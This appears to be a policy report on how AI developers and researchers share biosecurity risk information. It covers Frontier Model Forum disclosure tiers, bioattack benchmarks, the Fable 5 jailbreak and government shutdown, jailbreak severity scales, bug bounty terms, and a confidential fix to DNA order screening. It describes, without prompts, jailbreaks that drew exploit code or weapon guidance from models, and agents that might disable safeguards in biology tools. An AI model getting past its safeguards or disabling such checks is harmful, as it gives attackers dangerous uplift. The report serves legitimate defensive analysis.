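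The asymmetry also distorts the public record. A reviewer of all the published uplift studies would find full figures for the reassuring results but few for the alarming ones, and would probably underestimate how much models help. Readers who knew the Forum's advice could partly correct for this by treating a vague report as a bad sign, but then vague reporting would no longer conceal alarming results.

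*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) contains an example of a vague report. It mentions the team's earlier experiments, in which frontier models gave large amounts of operational help in a biological attack scenario, but says that non-disclosure and security restrictions prevent the team from attributing or describing the experiments. Readers therefore cannot find out which models were involved or what help they gave.

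Leading developers have disclosed more than the Forum advises. OpenAI kept GPT-Rosalind-6 at its High rating, yet the model's scores on a test of biological-risk knowledge are public. Anthropic also published its graders' estimates of how long experts would need to match the work done with Mythos 5.2. These disclosures are voluntary, and a company could publish much less and still follow the tiers.

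A developer can also leave the decision to outsiders, as the funders of the Active Site trial did. The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 post, *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, left the trial's advisory board to decide whether and when to publish. We can't know what the board would have done if the people with AI models had succeeded ten times as often.

### Proving that a model cannot do something

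An "inability safety claim" is the Forum's term for a developer's report that its model lacks a dangerous ability. The Forum reports that some experts want more transparency about such claims, across all eighteen kinds of information, but it does not adopt this as a rule. These experts reason that if the model really lacks the ability, the details of the test should contain little that could help an attacker, and that outsiders need to be able to check the claim because the developer may be using it to justify releasing the model.

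The argument's weak point is that a test can miss an ability. To get the best performance out of a model, testers use elicitation techniques such as connecting it to software tools (a form of scaffolding) or training it further on examples of the task (fine-tuning). A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try hard enough. GPT-6 Astra, for example, refused more questions and scored lower than GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights. Someone who saw only the lower score could easily underestimate what those weights can do.

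Checking an inability claim therefore requires knowing which elicitation techniques the testers used, and this is the one item on which the Forum reports an open disagreement. Many experts wanted testers to publish these techniques, but there was not enough agreement to put them in Tier 1. One argument for publication is that other researchers need the techniques to reproduce a result. Opponents worry that publication could help malicious users get more out of a model or draw their attention to what it can do.

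The risk of publishing an enhancement technique depends largely on whether attackers can apply it. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model on their own computers, so a published fine-tuning recipe for a biology task could be useful to an attacker without any changes. The recipe would be much less useful to an attacker who can reach a model only through its developer's website. The Forum doesn't distinguish between these cases and puts the details of all enhancements in Tier 2.

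In a footnote, the Forum offers a compromise by letting testers publish their approximate effort, such as the number of hours, and general principles, such as the fact that the model had access to tools. The Forum's summary table confuses this by listing "high-level" enhancements under Tier 2, although the footnote allows testers to publish high-level information. The Forum probably means that testers can publish an outline of their methods but not the details needed to reproduce them. The number of hours would expose a careless test, but even 500 hours prove little if the testers used the wrong techniques. Reviewers would still have to trust the developer or obtain the details through a trusted network.

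### A conflict with the agreement

The tiers and the agreement seem to conflict on jailbreaks. The Forum puts specific vulnerabilities in Tier 3, which covers information that testers should not share even with trusted networks, and its examples of trusted networks include "other AI model developers". Yet the agreement lists jailbreaks among the things members can send one another. If Anthropic found a prompt that got past its own biology safeguards, it could send the prompt to Google under the agreement, but should withhold it under a literal reading of the tiers.

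One possible explanation is timing. The Forum says that developers may share a vulnerability more widely once they have patched it or after a preset time, such as 12 months. Its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had shared "jailbreak repositories", and these may contain only jailbreaks that no longer work on the sender's models. This would remove the conflict but make the channel less useful, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's, and the other company would want to know before attackers try it. A 12-month delay would make a warning nearly useless because models change quickly. Anthropic, for example, released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026.

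Another explanation is that a second developer can be among those who need the information. The Forum says Tier 3 recipients "may include" the parties it names, so the list is not exhaustive. If Anthropic's jailbreak might work on Gemini, Google has to decide what to do, and the agreement allows it to use the information to repair its own systems. On this reading, members share information about vulnerabilities as affected parties, under a contract that limits how they can use it, whereas a trusted network under the tiers might have no contract.

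The need-to-know reading is more convincing, but a footnote to the tiers counts against it. There the Forum allows testers to share private datasets, another Tier 3 item, through trusted networks in some cases, and gives itself as an example of such a network. So it seems to have regarded its own members as a Tier 2 audience, and it made an exception for datasets but not for vulnerabilities. The Forum had been working on the agreement for about a year by then, so it probably knew what the agreement would allow when it left vulnerabilities out.

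The sender could also remove the details. The Forum allows trusted networks to learn that a model can be exploited if the report reveals neither the specific model nor the method. But members can apparently send one another working prompts, which reveal the method.

The Forum did not mention the tiers in the February update or in its May 2026 brief on information sharing. It is therefore unclear whether a member may send a biological jailbreak before repairing the flaw, who decides that another company needs it, or when the 12 months begin. The time limit works especially poorly for open-weight models, because a developer cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded. After 12 months the flaw would be as exploitable in those copies as before, yet the Forum's example would still allow wider sharing.

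OpenAI's repair of the early GPT-6.2 Astra variant shows how Tier 3 can work, because SecureBio published its account only after the fix. It is not publicly known whether Google or Anthropic heard about the flaw in the meantime.

### The virology test: public scores and restricted questions

Two test sets that the Forum helped pay for show who gets access in practice. Both received grants from the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million fund that AI companies and philanthropies set up in 2023. The Forum has managed the fund directly since June 2025, when the Meridian Institute, the previous manager, announced its own closure.

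According to the Forum's June 2025 post, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions with original micrographs and photographs, and its data is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers who work on AI and biological safety. The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, which helps explain why SecureBio can offer them to academics as well.

The Forum has not said who approves requests. SecureBio is the obvious candidate. *2025 in Review*, by two SecureBio directors (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), reports that SecureBio licenses evaluations to several frontier developers and that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited its tests in model documentation or risk frameworks. SecureBio's work has therefore reached xAI, which remains outside the Forum's agreement.

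The scores are much easier to find than the questions. SecureBio runs a public dashboard with results for models from nine companies, all tested under identical conditions. Identical conditions matter because developers do not always use the whole test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a full set of 279 questions, 172 of which require images, and gives results only for the remaining 107. Experts scored 21.1% on that subset, close to the 22% reported for experts on the original test. SecureBio may have removed some of the original 322 questions since 2025, or the developer may have received a different version. Readers who have only the published scores can't tell why the totals differ, and should be wary of comparing Beam's result with results on the full test.

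SecureBio keeps some other tests closer to Tier 3. Mueller and Donoughe describe one of these, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, as non-public. According to the Beam report, it deals with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. The report also discusses Beam's performance on the test, which fits the Forum's advice to publish high-level results even from private datasets.

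### The bacterial test: hazardous questions without answers

The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark is more sensitive because its subject is the attack itself. A team from two firms, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, asked ten biosecurity experts what a bacterial attack would involve, then divided the process into nine categories and 27 elements, and those into 117 tasks. Experts and non-experts wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask, of which 1,361 survived review. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team produced more than 7,000 candidate prompts and reduced them to 1,010. The team checked whether each prompt could reveal uplift, meaning that someone using ordinary search tools could not easily answer it.

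The team published the categories and elements, which it considered too general to add to the existing biosecurity literature. It restricted the ordered list of tasks to "vetted users" because the list might serve as a step-by-step guide to an attack. Ackerman and colleagues do not say who vets these users.

The danger of the prompts themselves is debatable. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* that the set does not include correct answers, which reduces the hazard of naming real pathogens. The lack of answers also prevents anyone from training a model on them to raise its score. But a thousand well-chosen prompts would still show an attacker what to ask about and which parts of the process ordinary web searches do not cover.

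Ackerman and colleagues prepared versions of the set with the names of bacteria and places blanked out. Releasing a blanked version might be a compromise, since the Forum already recommends removing the name of a virus from a published example question. The Forum has not said whether its review is considering this.

The trial run of the benchmark also shows a contradiction in the Forum's advice on naming models. The team tested an open-source model with jailbreaks to get around its refusals, and it refused only about 8.1% of the prompts. The team thought a safe model would refuse most of them even when jailbroken. Fifteen experts rated the answers. About 10% of the answered prompts crossed the team's lower threshold for concern and about 1% crossed the higher one, so the team judged the overall risk to be relatively low. It still withheld the model's name because, given the low refusal rate,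 it thought publicity might create an information hazard.

The Forum's advice supports both naming the model and withholding its name. The Forum advises testers to name a model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help fix the problem, but not to name a model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. The team's decision to withhold the name keeps a potential attacker from learning which model is most compliant, but it also keeps that information from a company that has built a product on the model and might want to add safeguards.

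The status of the full dataset is uncertain. In June 2025 the Forum wrote that the benchmark, its software and the related papers were "forthcoming, pending an information hazard review". It used the same words in its annual report that December, although the team's papers appeared the same month. The sentence may have been out of date, so it is weak evidence that the review was still going on. The Forum has not named the reviewers or explained what would satisfy them, and its September 2026 list of publications has no title that indicates a release. Anyone who wants the data would presumably have to ask Nemesys Insights or the Forum.

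This is less transparent than managed access, in which a custodian checks applicants against stated criteria. Managed access was used for the data from Microsoft's repair of DNA order screening.

### What has changed since March 2025

The Forum promised to refine the tiers and said they would need regular review. Its publications list of September 2026 includes several later briefs on biology but no revision of the tiers. The current version appears to be the one from March 2025, which is still labeled preliminary in its title. A revision could exist without being public, since the Forum says on its *AI-Bio Workstream* page that it publishes biology material only after careful review by experts.

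The Frontier Model Forum's latest brief, published on 31 July 2026, covers AI agents that use biological tools. The Forum calls for stronger information sharing among AI developers, biological tool makers, governments and researchers, but does not discuss the tiers in the main text. Some of the risks it describes fit the tiers badly. For example, it warns that agents may ignore, bypass or disable the safeguards built into biological software, and may be able to reproduce some functions of restricted tools from published research.

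Suppose testers discover that an agent can switch off the safety filter in a protein-design program made by a university laboratory. The weakness involves both the AI model and the program, and the laboratory may be able to fix it faster than the AI company can. The Forum's examples of who should hear about a Tier 3 vulnerability are the model's developer, its deployer, the evaluator and national security bodies. The laboratory would probably also qualify as needing the information, but the testers might not think to include it. If they treated it as an ordinary trusted contact, they would tell it only that some model could be exploited, not that its own filter had failed.

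## Jailbreak reports between companies and from outside researchers

A jailbreak of one company's model may work on another's, because developers protect their models in similar ways. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

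Someone who finds a jailbreak can tell each affected company. They can also tell one company, which can pass it on through the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, since the agreement lets members report jailbreaks. The finder can also publish it, but then attackers learn of it too. In June 2026, a finding by researchers at Amazon reached the US government.

### Who told whom about Fable 5

The Amazon case concerned cyberattacks, not biology, but it is useful because Amazon and Anthropic are both members of the Forum, and because Anthropic and the government have both commented publicly on what happened.

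Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, to selected partners for defensive work. Amazon, which sells access to Claude and has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

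Anthropic has said little about how the government learned of the Amazon report; its June post says only that the government "became aware of" it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June, says that the order arrived at 5:21 pm that day without specific details of the security concern, and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. By then Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

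The government has said even less. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. In July a member of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, whether Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns beforehand. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

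The rest comes from journalists and their unnamed sources. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On 11 June, Jassy mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon may not have been acting on its own initiative. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

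Kessler's denial and the press reports could both be true, since a phone call can prompt an evaluation. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that the government ran its own tests once the issue clearly needed attention. But the order came only about a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent, which left little time for testing. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Amazon's report probably triggered a decision that some officials already wanted.

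There is no public evidence that Amazon used the Forum's channel. Anthropic did not mention it in its posts about the episode, and neither did Kessler in the testimony that S&P Global reported. Amazon may not have needed the channel, because as a major investor and business partner it has easier ways to reach Anthropic's engineers.

Using the channel might not have changed much. The agreement's published terms limit what a company may do with information it receives, but Amazon found the jailbreak itself. If Anthropic had found it and warned Amazon through the Forum, those limits would have applied to Amazon, and telling a government is not among the nine permitted uses.

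### What happened after the finding left the companies

The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone that night. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence. Kessler said such letters don't require the same review by other departments as licence applications do.

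Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic reported that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic had given her the report and had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but outsiders can check its comparison with other models if they have the prompts.

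According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) said Anthropic's first repairs weren't good enough and asked for more. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both the old and new safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts are second-hand, and they don't necessarily conflict, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap worth closing.

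On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which records Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing his department's evaluation of the remaining risks. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, about 19 days after the shutdown. Its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

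Amazon could not control what the government did with its finding. Jassy had reportedly told Bessent that he worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, but the order applied only to Anthropic's. An official told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. The finding also did not reliably reach other developers. A source told Axios that OpenAI, which was in its own talks about releasing GPT-5.6, had no view of Anthropic's discussions with the White House.

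The episode will probably make companies more careful about what they tell one another, since a company that warns five rivals about a flaw must now consider that one of them may tell an official. But the order did lead to a repair. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. The Forum's published terms don't let one member force another to repair a flaw that the other considers minor.

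A similar dispute about biology would be harder to settle in public. Anthropic could defend itself in this case by naming weaker models that do the same thing. If the jailbreak had produced dangerous advice about a virus, listing other models that give the same advice would have been an attention hazard. Anthropic would also have had more difficulty sharing the report with an outside expert who would then talk to the press. The public would have had less evidence for judging whether the company had been careless or the government had overreacted.

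### Two scales for rating a jailbreak

Anthropic concluded that companies and governments need a common way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Software security has had one for years, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Anthropic outlined a scale for jailbreaks when it announced Fable's return, and in July it published a fuller draft developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

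The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or ordinary tools can do the same | Output at the level of an expert, or a large speed-up for experts |
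| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | The effort needed to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

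A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other properties. Otherwise, its total score sets a minimum level. Raters can raise that level, for instance if a fix is unlikely soon, but they cannot lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain because, as SecurityBrief UK explained, scanners and existing models can already find the flaw. On Anthropic's account of the facts, Amazon's finding would probably also be a CJS-0. This doesn't make the scale wrong, but Anthropic wrote it while in a dispute with its government, and its own case would hardly count under it.

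The comparison with existing tools also means that the least careful developer can set the standard. If a popular model freely answered a dangerous question, a jailbreak that extracted the same answer from Claude would score zero. The score fairly measures how much the jailbreak adds to the danger today, but it gives other developers little reason to keep their safeguards strong.

Under the confidentiality rule, a technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, so a company could lower a jailbreak's severity score by persuading the finder to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy reduces the immediate danger, but someone else may find the same technique the next day.

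The Forum then published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the framework scores four components from 0 to 3, including capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The components are grouped into severity and likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical. The Forum invited comments until 21 December.

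Neither scale covers biology. Anthropic's has "cyber" in its name, and Kumari's *Explained* describes the Forum's as a method for measuring attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards. Extending them to biology would mean rethinking breadth and ease of weaponization as well as replacing the examples. Breadth matters in cybersecurity because an attacker with a versatile technique can hit many targets, but a jailbreak that gives expert help with one dangerous virus could be worse than one that gives mediocre help with twenty. Someone with a hacking tool can use it at once, whereas someone with good advice about a virus still has months of laboratory work to do, and most of the novices in the Active Site trial failed at that. Counting the laboratory work would rate almost every jailbreak as hard to use, while ignoring it would make chatbots look more dangerous than they are.

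A Forum member that receives a warning about a biological jailbreak has no published scale for judging how urgent it is, though the Forum may have a private one.

### What outside researchers have to sign

Many people who find jailbreaks work outside these companies. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In August 2026 they wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For CBRN weapons, that route is a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws.

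A researcher has to be accepted into the bounty and sign a non-disclosure agreement before submitting anything, and the company grades the submission against criteria that the researcher cannot see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's terms, which forbid participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent", and OpenAI's, which read "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Some bounties are also open for only a month or two and cover particular products or kinds of attack.

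A virologist who finds that one jailbreak extracts dangerous advice from both Claude and ChatGPT might join Anthropic's bounty and report it there. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is legally unclear whether she may then tell OpenAI. Anthropic could presumably pass the jailbreak to OpenAI through the Forum, but she would have no way of knowing whether it had. She also could not safely take her concerns to a government, since the bounty agreements make no clear exception for that. Jassy, who is not known to have signed such an agreement, reached the Treasury Secretary in a day.

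Researchers who stay outside the bounties have even fewer options. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google has argued that these programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on reporting buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found nowhere to describe a method and no assurance that anyone would act. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received an automated reply.

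Good contacts at AI companies only partly help outside researchers get jailbreaks fixed. Gleave's organisation knows people at most of the leading developers, and he and Barton-Cooper report that companies listen to it but dispute how severe its findings are, decide alone when to make repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. They think companies have an incentive to underrate jailbreaks, because developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave and Barton-Cooper have a stake too, since they find jailbreaks and people tend to think their own discoveries are serious. Outsiders can't tell who is right in a particular case while the criteria and the findings are both private.

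Anthropic has offered better terms for reporting cyber jailbreaks. After the Fable 5 episode, it opened a programme for reporting them in that model. The programme pays nothing, but anyone can take part without a non-disclosure agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast with biology to outside pressure, since the government had just shut down a model over a cyber jailbreak and nobody had done that over a biological one.

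### Secrecy until a fix, and afterwards

Pressure is probably only part of the explanation, since publication also does more good in cybersecurity than in biology. When a software flaw is published, thousands of organisations learn what to repair, and Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that such reports help defenders more than attackers. Defenders have much less to repair after someone publishes an answer about how to grow a pathogen, and nobody can withdraw that answer.

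The companies have a strong case for keeping a jailbreak secret until it is fixed, and their critics accept it. An attacker who reads about a working jailbreak can use it until the developer blocks it, which may take days or weeks. Anthropic says it wants itself and its safety partners to find and fix major jailbreaks before malicious actors can use them. The Forum's reporting tiers likewise keep specific vulnerabilities private until they are patched or a preset time arrives.

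The case for secrecy is weaker once the developer has fixed the flaw, but a variation of the prompt may still work, the original may work on another company's model, and the answers it produced are still dangerous. These are good reasons to keep prompts and answers secret indefinitely. They don't justify hiding that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the repair took. Anthropic's confidentiality terms cover resolved jailbreaks and make no exception for these facts.

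Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose similar limits on confidentiality. They want agreements to keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and to let them tell governments and other affected developers sooner. They also want companies to publish their grading criteria, and the Forum to publish how much its members use the information-sharing agreement. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, grade them, notify every affected company at once and set a deadline for publication.

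Their model for the clearinghouse is the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws among companies since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process, though it depends on developers choosing to respond. Biological reports would be harder to handle, because the clearinghouse would need specialists to judge whether a model's answers were dangerous, and a collection of working biological jailbreaks from several companies would be a valuable target for theft.

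## Microsoft's confidential repair of DNA order screening

Microsoft has already led a repair much like those the proposed clearinghouse would organise, though the biosecurity flaw was in the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders rather than in an AI model's safeguards. Microsoft's researchers found the flaw in autumn 2023, told a small group, helped to fix it and published the work in *Science* two years later.

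Scientists who want to study a protein often order the DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company. Many of these companies check both the customer and the sequence. Their software compares each order with known toxins and pathogens and flags close matches. AI protein design weakens this method. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Design tools can propose a different chain that should fold into nearly the same shape as a known toxin, and the software can miss it because the sequences don't closely match.

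### Who heard first

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity in October 2023. He asked Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his team, whether freely available AI tools could rewrite toxic proteins so that DNA order screening would miss them. Wittmann used such tools to generate thousands of versions of the poison ricin, all of them only on a computer.

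The two researchers first went to the DNA manufacturers. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they worked with the leaders of Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and the rewritten sequences passed both companies' filters. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that there were four companies and that virtually all the potentially harmful sequences got through.

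Soon afterwards, Horvitz and Wittmann quietly shared a paper with a few trusted contacts, including biosecurity officials at the White House science office, Horvitz said on a Microsoft Research podcast. One official described the result as the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a cybersecurity term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. The Tech reports that Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, brought the paper to the workshop and advised the researchers against distributing it.

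Officials restricted Fable 5 when they heard about its flaw. In the DNA screening case they had nothing useful to restrict, because anyone could already download the design tools and suspending the screening software would have removed a defence.

### Repairing the software in secret

Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security executives and adopted their practice of telling only the people who can fix a flaw until a patch is ready. The team modelled its response on the computer emergency response teams that handle software flaws. The team's members came from Microsoft, the two DNA manufacturers, several makers of screening software, the University of Birmingham and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva.

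Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, asked whom the group could safely tell. The team reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include. This rule is more definite than any the Forum gives for its trusted networks. The secret was also hard to protect, since a skilled outsider could have found the same flaw in an afternoon.

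Wittmann said on the podcast that all the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. But the early work covered only ricin, and a patch for one toxin might have failed on others, so the team expanded the test to 72 proteins. These were 62 toxins, most of them under export controls or similar restrictions, and 10 viral proteins. The team generated between a few hundred and a couple of thousand variants of each and used them to test and improve the software.

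Around July 2024, the team disclosed the flaw to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has more than 40 member companies and organisations in ten countries, and told members where to get the updated software. James Diggans, who chairs the consortium's board and works for Twist, recalled that members were grateful to get a fix along with the problem. He helped lead the project, so he is not a neutral source, but the reaction he describes is plausible.

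For about nine months, manufacturers outside the group screened orders without knowing about the weakness. Those that used a patched product may have had the first fix anyway, but a company with its own software would not have known to look for the problem. The delay probably did little harm, because an attacker would have had to discover the flaw and then produce a working toxin. But companies outside the group could not weigh that risk themselves and decide whether to take precautions, such as having staff check unusual orders by hand.

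### How many variants the software caught

The expanded test used more than 70,000 variants according to Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, and more than 75,000 according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. One screening tool initially flagged only about 23% of the variants, and in some cases detection of the ricin variants fell to zero. Most of the software makers then released upgrades, which raised average detection to 72%, Ticong reports.

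Many of the variants would probably not work as toxins, so missing more than a quarter of them is less serious than it sounds. The team predicted the shape of each variant by computer, then scored how reliable the prediction looked and how closely the shape matched the original. Variants that scored well on both were the most likely to keep the original's function. The upgraded tools caught nearly all of these, though WBHM notes that a small fraction still got through.

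These figures depend on predictions, because the team did not make the proteins. It could not know how many of the variants it counted as dangerous would do any harm, or whether some of those it discounted would.

The patches also protect only companies that screen orders, and Ticong points out that some DNA vendors do not. Microsoft says that the patches are in use in screening systems worldwide, but it has not said how many companies use them.

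### Deciding what to publish

Most of the delay came after the repair. Wittmann said the team wrote its paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out what to publish and how. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a "two-year confidential project" that included ten months of work with partners on the patches. However, the flaw was secret for less than two years, because the team released a preprint without sensitive details in December 2024.

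The team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full disclosure so that other researchers could repeat and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. The team settled on a compromise and submitted the paper to *Science*, but the peer reviewers asked for some of the withheld details. Microsoft and IBBIS then designed a system of controlled access, which the journal accepted. The paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, appeared on 2 October 2025 with much more information than the preprint.

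IBBIS holds the withheld material at three levels. The first is the rewritten protein sequences, the second adds a record of which ones the screening tools flagged, and the third is the software that produced the sequences. For each level, the researchers asked whether publishing the material would make an attacker's work easier than free tools already made it. The second level is more sensitive than the first because it would show an attacker which sequences the tools missed.

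A university researcher who wanted to check the reported detection rates would need the second level, and would have to tell IBBIS who she is, where she works and what she plans to do. A committee of biosecurity experts would review the request. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, said reviewers look for reasons to exclude people rather than to admit them, so a recognised institution and a sensible purpose should usually be enough. If the committee refused, it would give her a list of reasons, which she could dispute. If it agreed, she would sign a usage agreement with non-disclosure terms before receiving the data.

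Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS can no longer do so. Material can lose its restricted status when the risk subsides, but when Horvitz announced the scheme he did not specify what would count as a lower risk or who would decide. That matters because a steward has little to gain from releasing sensitive data and would take the blame if someone misused it.

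### What outsiders can check

Microsoft and its partners disclosed the weakness, the organisations that worked on it, and the detection rates before and after the repair. The Frontier Model Forum has not disclosed these details for any repair under its agreement. Microsoft and its partners' paper was peer reviewed, and researchers can apply for the data to check its numbers. The Forum has published no comparable rules for access to its restricted test sets.

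Scientists outside the project seem to have found the evidence persuasive. Jon Arizti Sanz, a biosecurity researcher at the Broad Institute, told The Tech that the paper was one of the first to offer "really clear evidence" that AI-designed proteins could evade screening. Alexanian said signatories of a set of commitments on responsible protein design reacted similarly to the preprint. Other papers they had read about AI and biosecurity contained little data, often because researchers feared creating an information hazard.

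The steward, IBBIS, is not fully independent, though. Alexanian is a co-author of the *Science* paper and Microsoft funded the scheme, so a researcher who suspected a mistake would have to apply to an organisation that helped to produce the result. The duty to give reasons for a refusal reduces this problem. Regular figures on how many people apply and how many are refused would reduce it further.

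### Later tests of the repair

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the repaired software still worked when a customer ordered a gene in short pieces. They cut up the DNA for 5,505 proteins of concern, most of them rewritten by AI, and ran the pieces through four screening tools, along with pieces of DNA for harmless proteins. Two tools reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (DNA units). A US government framework called for detection at 200 nucleotides and recommended 50 by October 2026. Of the other two tools, one missed many dangerous pieces and one raised too many false alarms, but different versions of both did better.

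For 50-nucleotide pieces, the tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1 that counts both missed threats and false alarms. Wittmann and colleagues warned that this spread makes choosing a tool risky for manufacturers, because one that handles traditional threats well may be weaker against heavily redesigned ones. But the paper identifies the tools only by number, so manufacturers can't use it to choose between them.

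The test was also easier than it might appear. The team used only rewritten proteins that at least three of the four tools had flagged in the earlier study. That was reasonable for testing whether cutting up a sequence hides it, but the result does not cover the variants that had already escaped detection. The team also reused its old variants instead of generating new ones with newer design tools. Diggans had said in 2025 that he would like to see the original study repeated every six months, because the tools behind it were already two years old.

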